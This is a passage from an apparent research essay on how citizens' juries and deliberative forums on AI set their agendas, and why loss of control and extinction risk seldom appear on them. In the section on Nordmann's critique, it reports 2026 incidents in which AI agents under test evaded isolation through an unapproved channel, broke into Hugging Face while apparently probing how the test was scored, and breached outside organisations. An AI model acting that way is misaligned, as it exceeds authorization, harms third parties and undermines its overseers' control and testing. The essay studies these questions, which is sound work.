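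The council then handed the drafting to a panel. Involve, which designed and led it, says that 19 residents met on three Saturdays in September and October 2021 to build consensus on the role and content of the charter. A second panel followed in January 2023. The law already limited what the council could do with personal data, and UKAuthority's *Camden Council adopts data charter* quotes the council as saying that the charter applies "above and beyond the legal basis set out in law". So residents were deciding how the council should use the discretion that the law leaves it, which makes this the clearest of these cases in which the panel's remit matched the commissioning body's power.

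In *Camden's Generative AI Pilot Programme*, Camden Council says that the charter guides its use of AI as well as data, and promises uses that benefit residents, protect privacy, and are open and transparent. These promises are sensible, but the first panel met in 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, and advised on how a council should handle records. The council is now applying principles from an agenda that suited its powers then to a technology that works quite differently.

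The Liverpool City Region asked a residents' assembly the wider question of what "trustworthy and beneficial data and AI innovation" would look like for the region, as Public Digital's *Liverpool City Region Residents' Assembly* records. The Civic Data Cooperative, a project funded by the regional authority, ran the assembly, which had 59 members. Slides by the Cooperative's Gary Leeming list some very broad questions, including what kind of future people want from AI and whether the powerful are regulating themselves. The assembly produced a charter of 11 principles, among them security, privacy, accountability and oversight. Organisations in the region will use the charter to plan and evaluate projects, according to the LCR Civic Data Cooperative's *Liverpool City Region Residents' Assembly on Data and AI Innovation*. A question about the future of AI can be raised and still not appear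 in the output if the output has to be something a region can apply to projects.

### Topics from a manifesto

The commissioner in the Cambridge case, the University of Cambridge's flagship AI programme ai@cam, had no public powers. In September 2024 it held two one-day dialogues, one in Cambridge and one in Liverpool, for 40 people in total. It worked with an ethics centre at the university and hired a research agency, Hopkins Van Mil, to design and run the dialogues. They covered how AI could help with four of the Labour government's "missions": health, education, crime and policing, and energy and net zero.

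Participants worked from prepared lists of more than 60 issues. Harris, Kinsella and Mendez-Sayer (2024), in *AI and the Missions for Government*, say that the issues came from the Labour manifesto and from policy and think-tank papers. They included hospital waiting times, shoplifting, poorly maintained school buildings and the state of the electricity grid, but none was about dangers from AI itself. Participants could add anything they thought was missing before choosing one or two issues to discuss, but loss of control over AI would have been out of place on a list of problems in the NHS.

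The organizers also polled participants at the start and end of each day, asking each for one concern about AI for the future of the UK, and printed the answers. Before the group discussions, someone in Cambridge wrote "AI going out of control" and another feared that humans "might be at risk". In Liverpool, one participant wrote "Robots taking over", and another asked who was in control of AI and what was stopping it from taking over. After a day discussing public services, a few people in Cambridge still gave such answers, and one wrote that AI would take over the world. The phrases are too short to interpret with confidence, and one Cambridge participant who mentioned robots taking over was talking about jobs.

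These worries had little effect on the conclusions. In the last 50 minutes participants discussed the broadest question of the day, what would have to happen for AI to develop in the public interest. They asked for independent regulators with real powers, limits on the influence of technology companies, and back-up plans in case essential public systems fail. The chapter on these safeguards mentions a takeover only once, in a quotation from a Cambridge participant who called fears of robots "a distraction" and was more afraid of big companies. This could mean that most people in the room found corporate power the more serious problem, but it could equally mean that a day spent on teachers' workloads and smart meters had not prepared them to say much about a takeover.

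The focus on public services also reduced discussion of job losses, a present harm. Many participants raised the subject spontaneously in the opening discussions, but Harris and colleagues report that the focus on issues such as workload and staff retention then "shifted discussions away" from it. As in the RSA's jury, the narrowing affected other topics as well as catastrophic risk.

Legal powers don't fully explain the agenda of ai@cam's dialogue, because a university has no statutory duty that its agenda could match. ai@cam wanted to inform national policy, and it organised the dialogue around decisions that ministers said they were about to take. An organisation without powers can take its agenda from the body it hopes to influence. But the British government's powers are broad, covering national security and the regulation of AI companies as well as schools and hospitals. Its published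 priorities therefore explain the Cambridge topics better than its powers do.

In a follow-up even closer to practical decisions, almost 100 Cambridgeshire residents drew up principles for AI in local government between November 2025 and May 2026, then examined six live projects on problems such as planning, housing and fly-tipping. *The next phase of the AI conversation* (ai@cam, 2026) reports that people have moved from asking whether local government should use AI to asking where it is the right tool. This finding is useful to a council, but it is weak evidence about the wider public conversation because the organizers had invited these residents to discuss AI in local government.

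### Institutes that do work on catastrophic risk

If commissioners ask about what they are responsible for, we would expect bodies responsible for catastrophic risk to ask about that. The obvious example is the UK's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its researchers test advanced models for dangerous abilities. According to techUK (2025), a trade association, its priorities also include technical work to keep AI systems under human oversight, so its work covers loss of control.

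The AI Security Institute does not appear to have held a public deliberation on catastrophic risk. Its posts from May and June 2026 include a joint statement with Germany, a release of software for testing models and a study of whether AI systems admit to being AI. A few weeks of posts can't rule out an earlier deliberation, and counterpart institutes in other countries may have held one without attracting notice. Still, such an exercise would have been new for a government institute, which would probably have publicized it.

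By contrast, the Incubator for AI, another unit in the same government department, builds software for civil servants, including Consult, a tool that analyses responses to government consultations. In May and June 2025 Nesta, a British innovation charity, brought together 144 people in 18 workshops to assess Consult. According to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Social Readiness*, 60% were positive about its use in public services, and the incubator accepted all the recommendations, which included trying other AI models and measuring the environmental impact. Nesta designed the process, so the incubator did not simply write its own remit, but it did have a product that it could change in response to what people said.

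The AI Security Institute lacks that kind of power over its subject. It isn't a regulator, and it cannot license a model or forbid a company to train one. If a jury recommended a halt to the most advanced systems, the institute could only forward the recommendation to ministers. Secrecy is another obstacle. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that only governments can test for national security risks, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. The OECD's principles tell organizers to publish all the evidence that participants see, so jurors could hear published research but not some of the findings that most concern the institute.

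Neither obstacle is decisive, because the institute makes choices on which the public could advise, such as which dangers to test for first, how to divide its grants and how much to publish. Twenty people could answer the question "Which risks from advanced AI should government researchers examine first?" in four days, and the institute could act on their answer. So the lack of an exercise only partly supports the explanation based on powers. It fits the idea that a body needs a decision to make as well as a relevant subject, but the institute had decisions to make and nobody seems to have put them to a jury.

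Deciding how much risk society should accept is the job of ministers and Parliament. Even people who want a national deliberation tend to keep to familiar subjects. In spring 2026 the University of Edinburgh held a one-day event for 99 people, who made recommendations to the Scottish and UK governments on AI skills, national infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight. The university's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* puts a citizens' assembly at the centre of that oversight, but the subjects announced alongside it are ones that government departments already manage.

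### Money, expertise and the fear of alarm

Lack of money could explain why public bodies hold few deliberations, but it explains their choice of topic much less well. The OECD's *Identifying systemic challenges for citizen participation in policymaking* lists money and time among the things that participation requires. The AI Security Institute, however, says it is mobilising more than £15 million in research grants, several times what NHS England allocated to its whole programme, so it could afford a jury. Money does matter in another way, because outside funders have their own interests. For example, the Wellcome Trust, a health research charity, helped pay for Camden's panels and would have been an unlikely sponsor for a panel on runaway AI.

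The OECD also says that officials need new skills to run such exercises. Commissioners can hire people with these skills, as the ICO, NHS England and ai@cam did. Subject expertise is harder to hire because an organizer first has to notice that it is missing. The ten specialists at the Cambridge and Liverpool workshops worked in fields such as health informatics, law, machine learning and computing education, and none had a job title that mentioned AI safety. That was a reasonable panel for the four missions, but a participant who asked what would stop AI from taking over might have found nobody in the room who studied the question. The lack of expertise followed from the remit here, but it would also help keep the next remit narrow, since organizers often build on the contacts and materials they already have.

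Fear of alarming people is the hardest explanation to test, because organizers are unlikely to record it. Several of these bodies had reason to worry about this. NHS England's *National engagement on data* lists building public trust and confidence in the use of data among the programme's aims, and a frightening session on AI would not have helped. The RSA's satisfaction at calming its jurors' fears also suggests a wish to avoid alarm. But commissioners have not avoided disturbing subjects in general. The ICO's jurors discussed fatal misdiagnosis and police decisions about offenders, and NHS England raised the possibility that linked records could lead to some people losing their support. Both bodies could do something about those dangers. If fear of alarm were the main reason for leaving out catastrophic risk, these topics should have been missing too.

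## Are present harms easier to deliberate than catastrophic scenarios?

Even a commissioner with power over catastrophic risk might leave it off the agenda because ordinary people would struggle to discuss it. Discrimination or job loss might suit a jury better for four reasons. Participants have lived through these harms, researchers have better evidence about them, and governments have practical ways to deal with them. People may also think more vaguely about events that are distant or unlikely. Experience and practical options do favour present harms, though by less than it first appears. Researchers have struggled to replicate the findings behind the psychological theory about distance.

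### Lived experience

A tenant rejected by a scoring tool can tell a citizens' jury what the refusal letter left out, but nobody can testify from experience about AI escaping human control. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper on how to mobilise the public about AI, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) connect this to the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember information better when it relates to them. They think takeover scenarios fail to engage people partly because such scenarios resemble nothing in anyone's life.

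However, exercises on present harms have relied less on personal experience than one might expect. The ICO's jurors relied on witnesses for much of the experience they needed. As the RSA recognised, people who have suffered a harm may also be a small minority of participants. Personal experience also doesn't show people what a government should do. Trippenbach and colleagues describe focus groups in which people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

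People also have some experience that bears on catastrophic risk. Most adults remember a pandemic, and people who have worked in factories know about emergency stop buttons and managers who discourage their use. Such experience might help a juror judge whether to trust a company to switch off its own product, though it won't help her judge whether an AI system could evade its operators.

### Evidence, and Nordmann's "if and then"

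Investigators can test for many present harms directly. For example, they can send a scoring tool pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and count the refusals. A jury on extinction risk would hear experts disagree about the probability and would have no past cases to check their estimates against, so twenty laypeople can't work out in four days whether the chance is one in ten or one in a million.

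But some present harms depend on forecasts too. Fear of job loss is partly a prediction, and the research that Trippenbach and colleagues review is mixed. Some recent studies suggest that AI is starting to displace entry-level workers, while a German study covering 2000 to 2020 found no sizeable effect on workers' well-being or mental health. People still discuss unemployment publicly even though the forecasts are uncertain.

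The best-known objection to debating distant technologies comes from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) discusses predictions that nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules, would let people enhance their minds and live indefinitely. Nordmann noticed that arguments about such futures often begin with a possibility and end with a duty. Someone can legitimately say that if science could conquer ageing, withholding the treatment might be like murder. But the speaker then drops the "if" and claims that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder. The audience is now debating an obligation that would exist only if an unchecked prediction came true. Nordmann calls this foreshortening the conditional.

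Nordmann used AI as one of his examples. He criticised the proposal that criminal law should prepare to hold machines responsible if they gain more agency. He also criticised Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who later became known for his work on the dangers of superintelligent AI. Bostrom had argued that people should consider the possibility of human-level AI by 2050, because to suppose it will not exist by then would be a big assumption. Nordmann replied that this unfairly shifts the burden of proof, because almost anything would deserve attention if the only requirement were that no one could rule it out.

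His other objection is that attention is scarce. He thought that debates about reading minds through brain implants distracted ethicists from deep-brain stimulation, a treatment that was already affecting patients' moods. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, describe this as an opportunity cost. They also warn that social scientists sometimes present the public with dramatic visions of the future to get interesting responses, which can give the impression that the developments are real. This warning applies directly to convenors. King, Whitaker and Jones, in *Speculative Ethics*, side with Nordmann and suggest that fear of "grey goo", in which self-copying nanomachines consume the world, took up attention that ethicists could have given to whether nanomaterials are toxic.

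This objection is strong for juries, because jurors who spend a day on extinction have one less day for housing or policing. But critics make the same case for early preparation as safety-minded researchers do, and add that ethicists who wait until a technology arrives will have no guidance to offer while people are still developing it. King and colleagues themselves cite the Human Genome Project, which spent 5% of its budget on the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics. They report that this early work helped to produce guidelines and legislation, although the project's predictions about timing were wrong.

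Other writers take a middle position. Grunwald accepts speculation about future technologies as long as people make clear how much anyone can know, but he classes it as exploratory philosophy instead of applied ethics. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, which is mainly about information and computing technologies, argues that speculation can raise questions that nobody would otherwise ask. Nordmann himself does not object to public debates in which a society uses visions of the future to reflect on itself. He also recommends questioning the visions behind research that already has funding, without first deciding whether they will come true. By that test, a company's plan to build AI that works with little supervision is a proper subject for a jury today. His argument is a much stronger objection to spending a day on citizens' rights under a superintelligent ruler than to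 spending one on who supervises the systems that companies are now building.

Nordmann contrasted speculative futures with global warming, where the public and politicians had taken care to establish that the trend was real or highly plausible. Events in 2026 brought some fears about AI closer to that standard. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a brief independent investigation of a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The intruders were OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little help, and OpenAI was testing their hacking skills at the time. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged messages through a channel nobody had approved, and hundreds joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible,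 and later published its own technical report. Anthropic, another AI company, disclosed the same month that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that were set up wrongly.

A jury could now question the companies, investigators and victims about AI systems acting beyond their authorization, much as the ICO's jurors questioned people who knew about strokes and kidney transplants. This weakens the contrast between present harms and speculative risks. The Hugging Face break-in was not loss of control in the strict sense, because OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it knew what they had done, but OpenAI took about a week to find out.

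The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were taking a test, and METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the test was scored. Breaking into a company falls far short of killing large numbers of people or continuing to run despite a determined effort to shut the agent down. The incidents also don't establish the probability of either. A jury that heard about Hugging Face in the morning and extinction in the afternoon could easily drop the "if" as Nordmann described.

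### Options within reach

For most present harms, a jury can choose between specific measures, such as recommending a right of appeal, asking for an audit or telling a council not to buy the software. For preventing extinction, people are likely to think first of a worldwide halt or an international treaty, which few of the bodies that commission juries could bring about.

National governments could take smaller steps, however. Trippenbach and colleagues list several that could reduce both kinds of risk: safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability, transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers. They suggest that public anger over chatbots and teenage suicides could lead governments to introduce such measures, which might later help against larger dangers. They admit that reform might stop at shallow measures, such as age limits on chatbots.

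### Do people think more vaguely about distant events?

According to construal-level theory in psychology, the more distant an event seems, the more people think about its purpose and general features instead of its practical details. An event can seem distant because it is far away in time or space, because it is unlikely, or because it happens to someone unlike oneself. Extinction caused by AI is probably far off and, to many people, unlikely, so the theory predicts that a jury would discuss it in vague terms.

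Researchers often test this with a questionnaire that lists everyday activities and offers a concrete and an abstract description of each. Locking a door, for example, can be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". In 1998 the psychologists Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing such things either tomorrow or next year. Those who imagined next year chose more abstract descriptions, by 0.92 standard deviations, which is a large difference compared with how much individual scores typically vary.

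In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (2025), Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues repeated this experiment and a similar one on spatial distance, and designed two new ones for the remaining kinds of distance. In all, 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions tested 11,775 people. In the table, a positive number means distance made people's choices more abstract, as the theory predicts.

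| Kind of distance | What participants imagined | Original effect | New effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Activities tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | A new flat nearby or in a distant city | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social | Someone like or unlike themselves | No suitable study | −0.27 |
| Probability | A friend's house move with a 95% or 5% chance of happening | No suitable study | 0.03 |

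The effect of time was tiny, and those of space and probability were too small to distinguish from zero. The social result contradicted the theory, but it disappeared once the researchers accounted for how pleasant the descriptions sounded. The probability result matters most for catastrophic risk. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) had already found no effect in two close replications of a well-known experiment on unlikely events, each with more than 100 people.

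Other replications have had similar results. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory (2025)*, a conference abstract, reports that 19 of 20 published studies failed to replicate, with 6,513 participants in total. *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* is closer to what jurors do because it tested how harshly people judge an act, and it found no systematic effect of distance in time.

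Defenders of the theory dispute the large replication. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary, argues that many participants were inattentive, that some were not tested in their native language, that translations changed the meaning of the materials, and that some of the instructions meant to create distance were weak or confusing. It also reports a new study that found an effect of time. The theory may therefore hold in a narrower form, but an effect that appears only under careful laboratory conditions would be a poor reason to leave a subject off an agenda.

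The failed replications don't prove that jurors would think concretely about extinction either. The participants were mostly students who spent about eight minutes on a computer imagining things like painting a room, and nobody asked them to discuss AI. Even if the theory is right and people think about distant events in terms of purposes, jurors might produce a poor plan for inspecting data centres but still be well placed to say what risks a society should refuse to run.

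### What a message test measures

Trippenbach and colleagues compared the two kinds of risk more directly. The Centre for Future Generations produced their paper with the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, according to its summary, *From catastrophic to concrete*. The researchers wanted to know which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician.

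A survey on 20 and 21 October 2025 covered 1,063 people in the United States, with answers weighted by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. It tested 18 messages written for the survey, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the messages at random and asked which was most compelling and which was least, so a respondent saw each message about three times. This method forces people to choose, whereas on a rating scale they can rate everything as important.

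Messages about jobs scored highest overall. Messages about children came second and did well regardless of wording. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, and existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the paper's abstract overstates the result when it calls it the weakest theme "across all demographics".

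The ranking does not cleanly separate present harms from catastrophic ones either. Inequality and mental health, both present harms, scored below weapons of mass destruction, though the researchers suspect that anxiety about world events raised the weapons score. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the score for mental health. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly chosen sentence can change a theme's position.

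The test also shows only how the messages compare with one another, so a message that loses most of its comparisons can still worry people. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, while 57% expressed concern about jobs in the Seismic Foundation's own survey of five countries. They say extinction messages are weak because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and lack personal experience of the danger, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of this applies to AI. They also discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that did influence public opinion, and suggest it succeeded because many viewers remembered the Second World War.

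A campaign message has to move people to act without further explanation, whereas jurors are given an explanation and can ask whether a claim is true, hear someone dispute it and change their minds. The South Korean deliberative poll on nuclear weapons shows that people's first reaction to a question about mass destruction can be a poor guide to their considered view. A convenor who chose topics by their scores in a message test would also drop inequality, a choice few ethics-minded researchers would accept.

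### Questions that need no settled forecast

A jury could decide much about catastrophic risk without an agreed probability. Suppose jurors think no company should expose the public to more than a one-in-a-million yearly chance of mass death. One expert puts the chance from a new system at one in a hundred, and another at one in ten thousand. Both estimates are far above the limit, so the jurors can recommend refusing permission without deciding who is right. If a third expert says one in ten million, the jurors can no longer ignore the disagreement, and they have to decide whether the company must prove that the risk is below the limit or the regulator must prove that it is above. AI experts have no special authority on this question of fairness, or on whether a company may impose a risk on people who never agreed to it and will not share the profits.

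Nordmann suggests finding such questions by replacing "what will the future bring?" with "why should we now accept this or that promise of a technological future?" The answer to the second depends on what people value and on claims somebody is making today.

Suppose a convenor's first draft of the question for a national jury of 20 people is "Could AI escape human control?" Jurors would hear one expert say yes and another say no, then decide whom they found more convincing. A minister could do very little with a 12 to 8 vote on that question.

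The convenor therefore looks for a decision that somebody will have to make. If a system began to act outside its instructions, someone would need to stop it, so the question becomes "Who must be able to halt an AI system, and on what evidence?" Jurors can compare the company that runs the system, the customers who use it, a regulator and a court, as well as different kinds of evidence. They might insist on proof of damage, or accept a record of the system entering another organisation's computers, a complaint from a victim, or a failed safety test before anything has gone wrong. In the Hugging Face case, the victim disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so jurors might doubt that a company alone should have the power to halt its system.

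Jurors deciding when a regulator may halt an AI system have to weigh two risks. If the system also books appointments for 40 hospitals, a halt over a false alarm could leave thousands of patients without treatment that day. If the regulator has to wait for proof of damage, it may act too late. The jurors might recommend that the regulator can halt the system for 72 hours on evidence of unauthorized access, that the company must then justify a restart, and that hospitals must keep a manual booking system. A juror who thinks an AI takeover is science fiction could support this because ordinary software goes wrong, and so could a juror who fears extinction.

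The new question assumes that companies will go on building such systems and that someone will be able to halt them. But some jurors may want to prohibit certain systems, and others may doubt that anyone could stop a sufficiently capable one. The convenor can make room for both views by also asking, "Should anyone be allowed to build a system before showing that people can halt it?" Without that question, catastrophic risk becomes easier to discuss because most of it has been excluded from the discussion.

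## Did agendas change after ChatGPT and the 2023 extinction statements?

Agendas changed after ChatGPT and the 2023 extinction statements, but mostly because the technology did. Convenors began to ask about chatbots and then about AI agents, and some recruited participants from dozens of countries. The best-documented exercises still gave loss of control and extinction little or no place. Before 2023, few people outside the field had heard prominent researchers warn that AI might wipe out humanity. Since that year's publicity did little to put catastrophic risk on these agendas, a lack of public attention was probably not the main reason convenors had left it off.

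### Four events in twelve months

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anyone could type in a question and get back a fluent answer, computer code or a poem, so people who had never knowingly used AI could now judge it for themselves. ChatGPT is generative AI, which produces text, images or other material. Most of the systems that the earlier juries considered had classified things, such as stroke scans, or ranked people, such as job applicants.

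On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, published an open letter. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a pause if the laboratories refused. They were worried about propaganda and job automation as well as losing control of civilisation. None of the leading laboratories paused.

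The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a much shorter statement on 30 May. Its signatories called in one sentence for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, as it does pandemics and nuclear war. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning. The statement didn't explain how extinction might happen or propose a way to prevent it, which made it easy to sign but left a citizens' jury little to deliberate about.

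On 1 and 2 November the British government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a declaration that the most advanced general-purpose models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The countries and the EU also mentioned fairness, bias and privacy. Most invitees came from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. But that same month Connected by Data, a British organisation that wants communities to have a say over data, convened a People's Panel on AI.

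Days before the summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute published a review of research on British public opinion. People liked some uses of AI, for example in health and science, but worried about its use in decisions that affect their lives, such as who receives welfare benefits. They strongly supported protecting rights and thought AI needed regulation. The RSA's jurors had expressed much the same views in 2018. But the review covered only what earlier researchers had chosen to ask, so it is weak evidence about how people felt about extinction.

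### From sector uses to generative AI

Convenors could have responded to these events by moving their agendas from AI in particular sectors to generative AI, from national to global governance, or from present harms to catastrophic risk. The move to generative AI came first and is the easiest to document.

In Taiwan, 403 people had used Polis to discuss generative AI by 1 August 2023. They wrote 126 statements and cast 8,591 votes, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects. The organizers grouped the results into themes for facilitated workshops, so the participants helped choose the topics. But the workshops were for people who already knew something about the subject, and participants there worked through case studies.

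Meta held a much larger exercise on 28 and 29 October 2023, the weekend before the Bletchley summit. It ran this deliberative poll with Fishkin's centre at Stanford and the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the polling company YouGov interviewed about 16,000 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, the countries Meta had chosen. About 5,500 were interested in taking part. The organizers invited most of these and kept the rest as a control group, whose members answered the surveys without deliberating. Of those invited, 1,545 took part.

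The participants considered what principles should guide AI chatbots' interactions with users. The organizers had turned this question into 38 proposals under 12 headings and supplied arguments for and against them. The headings included whether a chatbot should disclose that it is a bot, which sources it should draw on, whether it may discuss offensive subjects, and whether people should be allowed to use one for romantic relationships. Participants met by video, and software managed the queue to speak, prompted quiet members and moved each group through the proposals. Participants could have suggested a question to the experts about loss of control, but they could not have voted on the subject because none of the 38 proposals covered it.

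After the forum, more participants thought that AI had a positive impact. The share rose from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States and from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain, and it also rose in Brazil and Germany. Participants also learned about a present harm, since the statement that gained the most support over the weekend was that chatbots replicate the biases in their training data. Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative and think the results apply to each country's whole population. That is a little generous, because YouGov draws on panels that people have chosen to join, and only about 39% of those invited took part.

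In October 2024, Meta held another forum, where about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed 19 proposals about AI agents. According to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from CDDRL, the Stanford research centre that includes Fishkin's lab, participants were optimistic about agents but wanted control over their interactions with them. They preferred agents that let users choose what is remembered, ask clarifying questions before producing anything, and are open about the tasks they complete. They were less comfortable with agents that complete tasks on their own without making this clear.

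These preferences are about a user's control over her own assistant, though they sound close to concerns about loss of control. They work well against an agent that books the wrong flight without asking, but help little if an agent breaks into another company's computers while doing a task its operator approved. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, the victim was not a user, and no consent setting would have protected it.

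Meta's forums have followed its products. The first was about the metaverse, the virtual worlds it was then promoting, and the next two were about chatbots and agents. This fits the idea that commissioners ask about decisions they can make themselves, since Meta can change how its chatbot behaves. But Meta also decides how capable its next model will be and whether to let anyone download it, and neither decision was among the 12 headings of the 2023 forum. Limits on Meta's powers can't explain the omission, because an AI company has more direct power over catastrophic risk than a data protection regulator or a city council.

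DeepMind only paid for the RSA's jury, but companies now sometimes commission deliberations themselves and can act on the results without waiting for a government. The Living Library, an online collection of work on governance, lists a technical paper by Canning Malkin and Nardine Alnemr that examines projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Exercises on particular sectors also continued. NHS England kept asking about patients' records, and ai@cam moved from the government's missions to local government. *Making good* (O'Keeffe, 2025) describes a broader project by the Ada Lovelace Institute, in which 47 people in Belfast, Southampton and the London district of Brixton discussed what the public good meant to them and then how AI related to it. Community researchers who knew each place hosted the discussions.

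Participants had strong views on facial recognition in policing and on AI in social care. They accepted that AI mattered to the economy, but doubted that programmes that approach social problems through technical solutions would do much public good. In March 2025 the Institute's researchers worked with them on four expectations. These were that AI should be fair and support people's abilities, care for human and community needs, advance humanity's needs with future generations in mind, and be used only where necessary and effective.

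These participants had much more freedom than the ICO's jurors, who chose between three imaginary systems. They used it to discuss fairness, local choice and whether society needs the technology at all. O'Keeffe mentions existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) only as part of the vision technology companies use to promote AI. None of the four expectations concerns it. Caring about future generations is a reason to care about extinction, but O'Keeffe's summary doesn't report any participant making that connection.

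### From national to global governance

Bletchley was the first in a series of international AI summits, and convenors have tried to bring the public into the discussion at that level. Few exercises have been global both in drawing participants from many countries and in sending their results to an international meeting.

Belgium's foreign ministry ran a citizens' panel on AI, with Belgian participants but aimed at the European level, during the country's presidency of the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2024. The ministry, Belgian FPS Foreign Affairs, explains that it chose AI because the subject had very recently become an "extremely hot topic". It sent out 16,000 invitations and selected 60 people at random, according to the news service Agence Europe (2024). The Belgian Federal Government's report shows that the participants met over three weekends under an oversight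 committee, and that the organizers recorded their attitudes to AI and democracy before and after.

This remit was far broader than those of the earlier juries. An Agence Europe notice from before the first meeting said the panel would discuss the future of AI in Europe, including safety and ethics, and make recommendations. Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, an account by the panel's convenor, says that members instead produced a vision of what is and isn't desirable in AI development. A vision suits the body that commissioned the panel, which chairs EU meetings for six months and cannot legislate alone. Missions Publiques also calls this the first citizens' panel focused on AI, which overlooks the British juries of 2018 and 2019.

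The panel presented nine key messages on 25 May 2024. The first, according to Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024), was that AI should help workers without replacing them. A notice from Press Club Brussels highlights two concerns that participants thought EU policy did not sufficiently address, the environment and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). They were comparing their concerns with the EU's AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI. The European Parliament had approved the Act in March and national governments on 21 May, so the panel's messages came too late to change it.

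Loss of control would have been on topic throughout, and governments had by then discussed it at Bletchley, yet the organizers highlighted jobs, the environment and deepfakes. Perhaps the members heard about catastrophic risk and found it less pressing. Or the speakers may have spent little time on it, which would have made the panel unlikely to stress it. The announcement mentions "safety", but the word could refer to faulty medical devices as easily as to loss of control.

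A later Swiss assembly had a similarly general subject. In November 2025 the AI centre of EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, brought together 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland with the help of the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) records 20 proposals from the assembly and a separate survey of 734 people. The assembly shows that remits were broadening, but not that they were becoming global, since its participants and organizers came from one region.

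The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that tests ways for the public to influence AI, held six Global Dialogues in 2025 with more than 10,000 participants in over 70 countries, according to its *Democracy and AI*. It uses AI to facilitate and translate the discussions, and says that participants consider trade-offs and disagreements before giving their judgement. The subject changes from round to round. One round was about AI that acts on people's behalf. Another was about whether people attribute consciousness to AI, according to the newsletter AI for Humanity's *Sigmund Droid*.

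The project calls this a "map of global public priorities" that institutions use in policy and in deciding how to deploy AI. But when a reader asked how it had carried out the round on AI acting for people, the Collective Intelligence Project replied that it had surveyed 1,000 people from around 70 countries. The results can describe the sample as a whole, but with about 14 people per country, they reveal almost nothing about Kenya or Peru. The method also sounds closer to an opinion poll than to a jury. The Global Dialogues are valuable because they reach people whom British and Belgian juries never will, but they reveal less about what people conclude after discussing a subject with one another.

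France held public consultations before its AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The final report, *Citizens and Experts Unite*, records strong support for a report card on companies' commitments and for clear thresholds for oversight. Participants also wanted a worldwide programme of AI education, a task force on job disruption, and mandatory standards for energy efficiency. They supported using AI in healthcare, climate action and the fight against disinformation.

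The thresholds come closest to catastrophic risk, because safety-minded researchers often argue that models above a certain level of ability should face stricter checks. But a regulator could also set a threshold for software that decides on welfare benefits. The recommendations combine the views of the experts, organisations and members of the public who were consulted, so the thresholds are poor evidence of what lay people wanted.

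The governments at the summit were moving in the other direction. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, the summit statement referred to Bletchley's aims only in passing. The commentary cites a report in *The Times* that the United States had demanded that the statement not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The United States and Britain then refused to sign the statement. If the report is right, the United States tried to keep both catastrophic risk and a present harm out of the same text.

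### From present harms to catastrophic risk

The table covers the later exercises on the points used for those held before 2023.

| Exercise | Question | Participants | Topics supplied | Loss of control or extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta forum, October 2023 | What principles should guide chatbots with users? | 1,545 in four countries, one weekend | 38 proposals under 12 headings | Under none of the headings |
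| Meta forum, October 2024 | How should AI agents deal with users? | About 900 in five countries | 19 proposals on memory, openness, personalisation and similar matters | Only users' control of their own agents |
| Belgian panel, 2024 | What future should AI have in Europe? | 60, three weekends | Several angles, including safety and ethics | Not among the concerns the organizers highlighted |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024–25 | What is the public good, and how does AI relate to it? | 47 in three places | Public good, AI, participants' own experience | In none of the four expectations |
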